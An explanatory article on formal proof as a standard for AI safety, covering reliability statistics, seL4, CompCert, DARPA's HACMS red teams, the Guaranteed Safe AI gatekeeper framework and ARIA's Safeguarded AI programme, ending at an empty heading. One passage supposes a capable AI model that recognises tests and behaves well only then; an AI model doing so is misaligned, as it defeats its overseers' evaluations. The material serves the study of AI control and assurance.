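# Formal proof and very high certainty as a standard for AI safety

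## What a formal proof establishes and what testing cannot

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a system, as modelled, satisfies a precisely stated property. Software engineers have used it on compilers, operating systems and drone control software. In AI safety, most assurance still comes from testing and expert judgement, but some researchers want the standard for powerful AI systems to be proof, or probabilistic bounds close to proof. Part of their work falls under AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most of the concepts, and much of the practical experience with them, are older than that field.

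A proof of this kind starts from a specification, which is a precise statement of the property to be proved, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory". For all but small exercises, people write the proof in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks every step. Mistakes in the assistant's code for finding proofs do little harm, because a small separate program, called the proof checker or kernel, accepts or rejects the finished proof. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to establish what it claims. It includes the checker, the specification, the hardware and, where the property concerns effects outside the computer, the world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment and of how the system's actions affect it. A guarantee is a proved statement, absolute or probabilistic, that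 holds if its stated assumptions hold.

### One input or all of them

Three lines of code are enough to show the difference between a proof and a test.

```
def limit(x):
    if x > 100: return 100
    return x
```

Suppose the specification requires the result to be at most 100 for every whole number x. Running the program on 250 and getting 100 confirms this for one input. A proof can cover every whole number with two cases. If x is above 100, the second line returns 100. Otherwise x is already at most 100, and the third line returns it unchanged. Testing could not cover every whole number. Even among numbers that fit in 64 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them.

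The same program shows how a proof can mislead. Suppose the number is the throttle of a motor, in percent. The program returns an input of −40 unchanged. This satisfies the specification, whose author forgot to include a lower limit, but it may wreck the motor. The proof also assumes that x is a whole number. Many programming languages have a special value, "not a number", for undefined results of arithmetic, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. Given that value, the program skips to its third line and returns something that is not at most 100. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case because the input is not a whole number.

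### Grades of assurance

Expert judgement is the most common grade of assurance and often the only one available. Reviewers read a design, ask how its makers worked and form an opinion. A good track record strengthens that opinion less than one might expect. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an assessor who knows only that a development method has succeeded in each of n past projects. They calculated the probability that the next product will also be sound as (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes out of ten, the eleventh product still has a one-in-twelve chance of being unsound.

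A failed test shows that something is wrong, but a passed test shows only that the system behaved correctly on the input tried. If the tester draws inputs at random from real use, a run of passes also supports an upper bound on the failure rate, with a stated confidence. A proof has no sampling error because it covers every input in the model, so any remaining doubt is about the trusted base.

Developers can combine these grades in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a successful process followed by a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

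### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%, since any larger p would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three thousand clean trials support a claimed failure rate below 0.1%, and a claim of one in a million needs about 3 million. A single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/n. Drug safety assessors use the rule for side effects that no trial participant has had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, because the absence of a side effect in a trial does not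 show that the drug is free of it.

A Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it on the test record, gives much the same answer. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, it therefore has a 50% chance of surviving a thousand more. Showing a median time to failure of a billion hours requires observing a billion hours without failure, unless the observer starts with strong prior beliefs. In one of their examples, an assessor who needs a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins.

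All these figures bound the failure rate under test. Applying them to real use requires further assumptions, most obviously that test inputs arrive in the same proportions as real ones. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 test inputs but one in 100 after launch. It will very probably pass 3,000 tests, and its failure rate in use will be ten times the supposed bound. Littlewood and Strigini observed that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert an estimate from one environment to another. Test results may also stop applying when the system is repaired, because the repair may introduce a new fault. They saw no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time again.

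The calculation also fails under deliberate attack, because attackers choose their inputs. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) write in *The HACMS program* that safety engineers traditionally plan for random, independent failures, whereas an informed adversary can drive a system into its failure modes.

The bound also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Most ordinary programs do, but a capable AI model may detect cues that distinguish a test from real use. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its failure rate under test can be zero however often it fails in real use. Running three million such tests instead of three thousand would not help, because the extra tests only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test.

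### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

In civil aviation, the classic case, the most frequently quoted requirement for transport aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10^9 hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

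In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated how long software would have to run to confirm such a figure. A failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight implies a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. But one failure is too little data to distinguish a good system from a bad one. In their example, a statistically respectable test needs three failures, which would be expected to take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

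They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how reliability improves as engineers remove bugs. In their data, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six stages of repair. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the aviation target after engineers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This works if the versions fail independently, but Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, because the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

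Testing can miss faults that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution. When they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they acknowledged that faster computers had made much longer simulated testing possible. Longer tests still leave other doubts, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can validate, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

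None of this proves that formal verification does better. Butler and Finelli stated that no experiment can compare it with rival methods at such low failure rates, so a preference for proof rests on extrapolation or on non-experimental reasoning. The main reason to prefer proof is that it excludes whole classes of fault, however rarely they would appear. Littlewood and Strigini described two weaknesses in 1993. Proofs can contain errors, though they expected better tools to reduce this problem. A proof also applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match reality. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that proofs could not yet do so for any problem.

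### What proof has achieved in ordinary software

In *seL4*, a team in Australia (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported a proof of full functional correctness for a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. A fault in the microkernel can undermine everything that runs on top of it. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

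The team described the kernel at three levels. The first is an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel does. The second is a more detailed executable specification, translated automatically from a prototype, which contains the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code. The proof, in Isabelle, establishes that each of the lower two levels refines the one above it, meaning that the upper level permits a matching step, from the corresponding state, for every step the lower level can take. Together, the two refinements imply that the C code does nothing the abstract specification rules out. The kernel therefore never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and always checks the arguments that programs pass to it. The model lets those programs do anything, so the result covers malicious ones.

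Most of the work went into invariants, conditions that hold before and after every operation, such as "each reference points to an object of the right type". The team proved more than 150 of them. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. Student projects and a port to another processor had found 16 defects in the code before verification began in earnest, and the proof of the C code then exposed 144 more. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of proof over testing, because nobody had yet tested the kernel systematically. None of the 144 was a deep flaw in an algorithm, because the earlier stage of the proof had already led to several hundred changes to the specifications, about half of them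 to correct bugs.

Klein and colleagues stated that their proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, cache handling, start-up code and hardware are correct. According to the group's website, Trustworthy Systems, 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C were verified. The abstract specification might also be wrong, though it is a third the size of the code and easier to reason about. Some of the assumptions were later proved. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the binary code correctly implements the C, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The seL4 project still runs test suites, including on code that the proof assumes is correct.

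The compiler problem also has a more general solution. CompCert, which Xavier Leroy built at the French institute INRIA, translates C into assembly code and comes with a proof in Coq that the output behaves as the source program requires. It is a rare case where a proof has been checked against a hard test. Csmith is a tool that generates random C programs to expose compiler bugs, and its developers used about six years of processor time to test CompCert. They reported, in a passage the seL4 project quotes, that as of early 2011 CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrongly compiled code.

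Fisher and colleagues collected the reported cost of these and other verified systems. Their figure for seL4 covers a larger, later proof and excludes the work on tools.

| System | Code and proof | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | 227 processor cycles per message, against 206 for an unverified rival |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines in all | 3 | Compiled code 12% slower than from the GCC compiler at its second optimisation level |
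| FSCQ file system | 24,000 lines in all | under 5 | 80% of a comparable file system |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than a twofold slowdown on most benchmarks |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 lines in all | 0.5 | 24% overhead |

Two differences may explain why seL4 took so much more effort to verify than CompCert. First, a compiler splits into stages that people can verify one at a time, whereas the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another. Second, a compiler's specification is short, since the output only has to mean the same as the input, while nobody can state briefly what a correct kernel does. The second difference matters more for AI systems because their desired behaviour is even harder to write down.

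DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, tested whether such components make a whole vehicle safer. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) first gave a "red team" of professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles and all their source code. The team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle and took over a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rebuilt much of the quadcopter's software and proved selected properties of it, including that it is memory-safe and that it drops any message lacking valid credentials. The red team spent another six weeks trying to break in and failed.

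The next round included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The engineers ran seL4 on the computer that handles communications, with critical code in one partition and ordinary, unverified Linux in another. This time the red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. The team could destroy the camera software there, and did so on the quadcopter during a flight, but it could not leave the partition or disturb the flight on either vehicle. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

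The red-team exercises are themselves tests, run by particular people over a few weeks, so they have the limits of any test. They are still good evidence, because the same sort of team with the same access had broken into every vehicle before the rebuild. The programme's scope was narrow. Fisher and colleagues state that it assumed the hardware was correct, gave attackers no physical access and addressed only security holes caused by implementation errors. Jamming could still keep messages from reaching the quadcopter. Fisher and colleagues also judged that fully verifying all software was well beyond what was possible in 2017, when the most demanding tools could handle programs of around 100,000 lines and needed experts with doctorates. AI systems that can write proofs may change the need for such experts.

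It is hard to say how often proofs of this sort fail in practice. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

### Unverified and unverifiable methods

In AI safety, an unverified method is one whose central claim nobody has yet proved or decisively tested. The C code of the seL4 operating system kernel was unverified in the same sense until 2009, but a team with enough money and patience could produce a proof. An unverifiable method is one whose central claim no available proof or decisive test could settle, so it rests on judgement. A plausible example is a training procedure that supposedly leaves a model honest even where it would gain from deceit. Nobody has a formal specification of honesty to prove things about, and a model that recognises tests can pass them all without being honest, so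 more effort of the same kind would not settle whether the procedure works.

Whether testing can establish a claim depends on the tools available and on how strong the claim is. Testing can show that a flight-control program fails less than once in a thousand hours, but not that it fails less than once in a billion. Regulators have handled the stronger kind of claim in different ways. The aviation software standard of the 1980s acknowledged that no available method could estimate such error rates with the required confidence. It therefore set no numerical requirement for software and called for good development practice and documentation instead, which Littlewood and Strigini considered far short of the assurance needed. Draft guidance for British nuclear plants told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater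 reliability had to get it from separate, redundant protection.

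## Guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a specification and a verifier

The proofs about the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler concern what software does inside a computer. An AI system that drives a car or balances a power grid can do damage outside the computer, so a proof that it is safe also needs a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general form for such proofs. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had each put forward proposals with a similar aim. They argue that developers of safety-critical AI should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, and that theory can make such guarantees possible. They compare this with the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate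 below 0.4% per decade.

### What each component takes in and puts out

The world model takes the current state of the world and an action by the AI system. It returns the possible next states and the system's observations, with their probabilities. Where nobody can predict the outcome well, it can return a set of probability distributions instead of one. For instance, a model of traffic can allow another driver to do anything within a certain range, and the guarantee must then hold for everything in that range.

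The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that somebody comes to harm, to the world model and the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The verifier calculates that number, or a range that contains it. Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies within permitted limits, which should ideally come from collective deliberation about acceptable risk. This definition does not depend on how developers trained the system or whether anyone can interpret its inner workings.

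David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, was then starting a research programme on the same idea at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding document, gives a sample specification. It requires a probability below one in 10,000 that at least one person comes to harm with the AI in control who would have escaped harm if the AI had done nothing.

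Even this short formula contains debatable choices. It does not count people who would also have been harmed by inaction, so a controller that fails to prevent an avoidable blackout does not violate it. It also treats one injury and a thousand injuries as the same event. Checking the proof will not reveal these choices, just as it would not reveal the missing lower limit on the motor's throttle.

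The final guarantee is that the probability of harm is at most ε, relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in that model. If there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each of n steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. The value of δ comes from judgement or data, not from the proof. If δ is 0.1%, the lower bound is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. Shorter periods also make the proof easier.

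### Levels of ambition

The framework covers a wide range of methods, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each option would give if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one scale does not correspond to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
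| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The verdict of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against known models | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Tests that vary a template at random |
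| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and humans audit | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input in unlimited time |
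| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same eventual coverage, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for humans to check |

The lower verifier levels are forms of testing. Levels 6 and 7 add asymptotic guarantees, which apply in the limit of unlimited time and do not bound the error when someone has to decide whether to deploy. Dalrymple and colleagues accept asymptotic guarantees in their formal definition but state that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A formal proof does not require level 10, because people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

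A single system can mix levels. Engineers might describe its sensors very rigorously and use a weaker model of the people around it. For complex environments, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help build the world model, for example by writing probabilistic programs that experts inspect. Bengio proposes training neural networks to sample from the theories compatible with the data. The most ambitious route starts from the laws of physics, and its main obstacle is the enormous amount of computation it requires.

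The paper's eight applications vary widely in difficulty. One, translating programs from C into Rust, is close to existing formal verification. Its specification requires the two programs to be equivalent and the Rust program to be free of certain security holes, and its world model needs to cover only the permitted inputs and the attacker's abilities. A medical diagnosis agent would need a model of the human body, and a "climate agent" would need one of the whole climate system under different interventions. Whether anyone can write adequate models and specifications for these two is disputed.

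### The gatekeeper

A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and if it is valid, the desired property holds. A gatekeeper allows an AI system's proposal to take effect only if it comes with a certificate that passes the check. The proposal can be a single action or a complete control system.

Dalrymple's founding document describes a workflow for certifying complete systems before deployment. AI assistants of roughly human ability help experts turn scientific papers, measurements and discussions into a world model and a specification. Humans review every change, much as programmers review code. A training process then produces an autonomous system that is easier to verify than an ordinary neural network, and another AI searches for a certificate. The certificate must show that the risk stays below the limit for every starting condition in a stated set,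 which may be infinite. Finally, a formally verified proof checker checks the certificate.

Dalrymple also describes a version that works during operation, using a simple backup controller whose only job is to keep the system safe:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The verifier looks for a proof that, after this action, the backup controller could still very likely bring the system to a safe state.
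3. If the verifier finds a proof in time, the action goes ahead.
4. If it does not, the backup controller takes over, and the proof from the previous step shows that it can very likely recover.

The backup is necessary because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, cannot be switched off safely. The argument for safety is inductive. If recovery is possible at the start and every approved action leaves it possible, it remains possible throughout. When the proofs are only probabilistic, small chances of failure can add up over many actions, so the chance of failure allowed for each action has to be much lower than the chance allowed for the whole operation.

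As with a proof assistant, nobody has to trust the part that searches for proofs, even if that part is an AI far more capable than its users. Earlier proposals for "boxing" a powerful AI restricted its channels to the outside world, whereas this approach restricts the content of its outputs, each of which the verifier must approve. That approval covers only what the specification and world model include, as a small example shows.

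### A certificate worked in full

Suppose a machine's stress level is a whole number that starts at 2. At each step, the level rises by one with probability 0.3 and falls by one with probability 0.7. The process stops safely if the level reaches 0, and the machine fails if it reaches 10. The operators want an upper bound on the chance that the machine ever fails.

The certificate is a function V, which assigns a number to every stress level x:

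```
V(x) = (7/3)^(x − 10)
```

At level 10, V is 1. It shrinks by a factor of 7/3 for each level further down and never becomes negative. Its useful property appears when one calculates its expected value after the next step:

```
0.3 · V(x + 1) + 0.7 · V(x − 1)
    = V(x) · (0.3 · 7/3 + 0.7 · 3/7)
    = V(x) · (0.7 + 0.3)
    = V(x)
```

V rises and falls with stress, and on average these changes cancel, so the expected value of V stays at its starting value however many steps the machine takes. At level 2, V is (3/7)^8, or about 0.00114.

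Let f be the probability that the machine has failed by some later time. A failed machine is at level 10, where V is 1, so failures contribute f to the expected value of V. The other outcomes contribute at least zero. Since the total is 0.00114, f cannot be larger than that. This bound holds for any later time, so the chance of ever failing is at most about 0.11%.

The check does not depend on how anyone found V. The checker confirms that V is never negative, that it is at least 1 at the failure level, and that its expected value does not rise at any level from 1 to 9. It then evaluates V(2). An exact formula also exists for this example and gives a failure probability of 0.093%. The certificate's bound is slightly higher because V is a little above zero at level 0, where the machine is safe.

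Suppose, however, that the real probability of a rise is 0.4. The exact chance of failure from level 2 is then (1.5² − 1)/(1.5^10 − 1), or about 2.2%, roughly twenty times the certified figure. The proof is valid, but it assumes that stress rises with probability 0.3, which is false of this machine. With the true probability, the expected value of V grows by 19% at each step, so the certificate would fail a check against a correct model.

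Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system in use for signs that its world model is wrong. In this example, monitoring would help, but slowly. Over 100 steps, the expected number of rises would be 40 instead of 30, a difference of about two standard deviations. A run from level 2 lasts only about nine steps on average, so getting even that much evidence would require data from around a dozen runs. The system could fail in an early run, before the monitor gave a warning.

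If the modellers instead admit that they know only an upper limit on the probability of a rise, they need a function whose expected value does not increase for any probability up to that limit.

| Highest probability of a rise that the model allows | Certificate V(x) | Certified chance of failure from level 2 | Exact chance if the probability is at its highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (7/3)^(x − 10) | 0.11% | 0.09% |
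| 0.4 | 1.5^(x − 10) | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | x/10 | 20% | 20% |

These bounds hold even if the probability changes from step to step, as long as it stays within the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution, saying that a world model should, where feasible, overestimate what might happen. This caution weakens the guarantee. If modellers can say only that a rise is no more likely than a fall, the lowest chance of failure they can certify is one in five.

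### Learned certificates for neural controllers

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises. Researchers use supermartingales, among other certificates, for machines whose states are far more complicated than a single stress level. The best-known related certificate is the Lyapunov function, which decreases as a system moves towards a stable state and so proves that the system will settle there. A "reach-avoid" supermartingale bounds the chance that a system reaches its target without first entering a dangerous region.

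If the controller is a neural network, the function V usually has no simple formula. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 revision of the ARIA programme's plan, gives the example of a network that keeps a power grid stable. A conventional proof may not be feasible for such a network, but developers can train a second neural network to serve as V. The training penalises this second network wherever it violates one of the conditions, for instance where the expected value of V rises after a step.

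The conditions must hold in every state, not just in the training examples, so the verifier has to cover the whole state space. It typically does this by dividing the space into a finite number of regions and proving a bound for each. If it finds a state that violates a condition, that state is added to the training data, and training and verification are repeated. The same counterexamples can be used to retrain the controller so that it becomes easier to certify. If the verifier accepts V, the bound follows by the same reasoning as for the stress level.

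Checking a learned certificate takes much more work than testing nine inequalities, especially when both the controller and V are large networks. Every such proof is also open to an error like the mistaken 0.3, because a learned V certifies the grid only as the equations describe it.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA put £59 million into trying to build these components. In the February 2024 plan, Dalrymple divided the work into three areas. The first was to create a common language for world models, specifications and certificates, and software to check them. The second was to adapt advanced AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could certify. The third was to apply the whole workflow to a real problem, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, and do better than existing methods in both performance and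 robustness.

Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he found that this restraint could be stable, meaning that no party would gain by breaking it alone. For this, the restraint had to last less than 15 years, and the restricted systems had to deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Both thresholds depend on the model's assumptions.

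ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to work on the machine-learning area. It funded a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full proposals, but cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the proposals were due. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. He had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win.

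His reasoning applies to searching for proofs and drafting models, which general-purpose AI may well take over. But that would not make a world model accurate, and the money went into tools partly meant to help people examine such models. ARIA also widened the toolkit's purpose from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and AI-assisted research.

ARIA then also dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical applications. According to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original objective was to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chat interface, but rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This weakens the case for gatekeepers even if the mathematics works, because a gatekeeper restrains only the systems behind it and offers little protection if anyone can obtain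 an equally capable system without one.

By the May 2026 plan, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser. Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, which led ARIA to move the £18 million from machine learning to tooling. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient to powerful AI. The gatekeeper remains a possible design for individual control systems, with a monitor and a backup controller, but the programme no longer relies on it as a general rule for deploying AI.

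The tools in the new plan are for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. Ammann describes a database that would accept certain changes only with a proof that they respect its constraints, so that every theorem it stores is true if the proof checker and its axioms are sound. As agents take over the proofs, people can focus on the specifications and assumptions. The approach doesn't require blind trust in the agents, but Ammann acknowledges that its usefulness still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

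Much of the work in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme so far is theoretical. In August 2026, its project list had 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active. One of these, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, studies supermartingale certificates for properties that unfold over time. On the practical side, a team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. This is groundwork for a certified system, which the team is still working with industrial partners to build and test.

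The programme's main practical test is now in cybersecurity. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" and one independent red team. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams spend six weeks building software and proving its key security properties. The red team, which can follow the whole process, then has a week to try to break the result, and the last week is for review. ARIA included a red team because the specification, the threat model or the rest of the trusted base may be wrong.

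This is a narrower task than certifying a power grid. The call restricts its claims to attacks that work by sending data to a computer, and excludes deception of staff, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. The world model can therefore be mostly a description of the hardware and of what an attacker can send. ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026. After the first deadline passed, it opened the competition to more blue teams on a rolling basis. ARIA said on a later version of its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it would name the successful applicants in the coming months.

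## Can the specification and the world model be made right?

Whether people can get specifications and world models right, and for which systems, is the main dispute about proof-based safety.

### The case that only proof will do

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work). They expect any AGI to break into computers as well as today's best human hackers, so it, or a malicious person using it, will search for whatever weakness exists. Their central step uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a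 powerful enough adversary may find that way. They argue that other kinds of evidence do not help, because an adversary can fake them but cannot prove a false theorem.

The completeness theorem supports less than this. It implies that a proof exists, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find or write down. A device with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10^301 possible states, far too many for a proof that treats them one at a time. Such a device might be safe even if nobody ever finds a proof, so the lack of a known proof does not show that it has a weakness. The theorem also covers only what follows from the axioms. If the axioms leave out a leak in the hardware, the proof may succeed even though the device is insecure. In a comment on Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro later made the weaker and more plausible claim that a complex system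 without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. The HACMS red team's success against every vehicle before the rebuild is some evidence for that claim.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the checks into hardware. Chips would run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Drones and laboratory machines would have "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks each action against formal rules before the device acts. Terrorists who wanted AI to design and spread a virus would face a barrier at every stage. Design software would produce only designs provably safe for humans, DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety, and drones would not take off without one.

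Some of the specifications in this plan are short. For example, a chip might be required to stop working after an expiry date, outside a permitted area, or when a regulator stops issuing the digital tokens it needs. "Nobody gains access without valid credentials" is also easy to write formally. Tegmark and Omohundro answer the objection that nobody can yet specify "don't harm humans" by saying that proof can achieve a great deal where specifications are easy. But "provably safe for humans" is not easy to specify, and most of the criticism concerns claims of that kind. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed a policy that would require less than certainty. It would make AGI illegal without at least quantitative safety bounds, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

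### From the model to the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) starts from the fact that proofs apply to systems of symbols. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool, PropCheck, to guarantee that bugs would not make the software fail. They proved nothing about the descent or about what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to programming and software. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail with flawless software. Dickson adds that proofs about physical behaviour would be so valuable that examples should already exist if such proofs were practical.

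Omohundro replied that the slow uptake of formal methods is some evidence of difficulty, but that AI is changing both the need for proofs and the cost of producing them. He gave the example of bridges, which engineers build with confidence by following detailed rules. They could write these rules in Lean, and anyone could then check a proof that a design follows them. A commenter answered that the rules work because designers want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro accepted that current practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and concluded that proofs must cover every attack available to a defined class of adversaries. Existing engineering rules don't do this, so translating them into Lean would not be enough.

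Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact if it states only limits, as the cautious versions of the stress model do. Such a model also doesn't need complete data about starting conditions, which Dickson thinks modellers will rarely be able to get. The difficulty is knowing that the limits are right. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to model the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but, as she acknowledges, it has no certified error bound, which a guarantee would need.

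Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, thinks a world model only moves the problem. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that someone would still have to convince him that the model matches reality, and that he would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he called it "risible" to claim that useful models of the cautious kind she describes are feasible. He added that monitoring a system for anomalies, which he favours, would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring tests whether it is. A monitor can still be too slow, as it was for the machine under stress.

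The two sides also disagree about how much physics can help. Roman Yampolskiy, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro considers known physics complete enough for everything that happens at everyday energies. A critic replied that nobody can calculate from those laws alone how water freezes under pressure, so engineers rely on measured regularities instead. Omohundro answered a related doubt, about predicting complex systems far ahead, by pointing out that a proof does not have to simulate anything. For a mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k, the energy

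```
E = ½·m·v² + ½·k·x²
```

stays constant, so the displacement x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the mass oscillates. This is the same kind of reasoning as the certificate for the stress level, and it covers an unlimited future in one line. But a real spring deforms if someone stretches it too far, and the formula then no longer describes it.

### Viruses, minds and other people's computers

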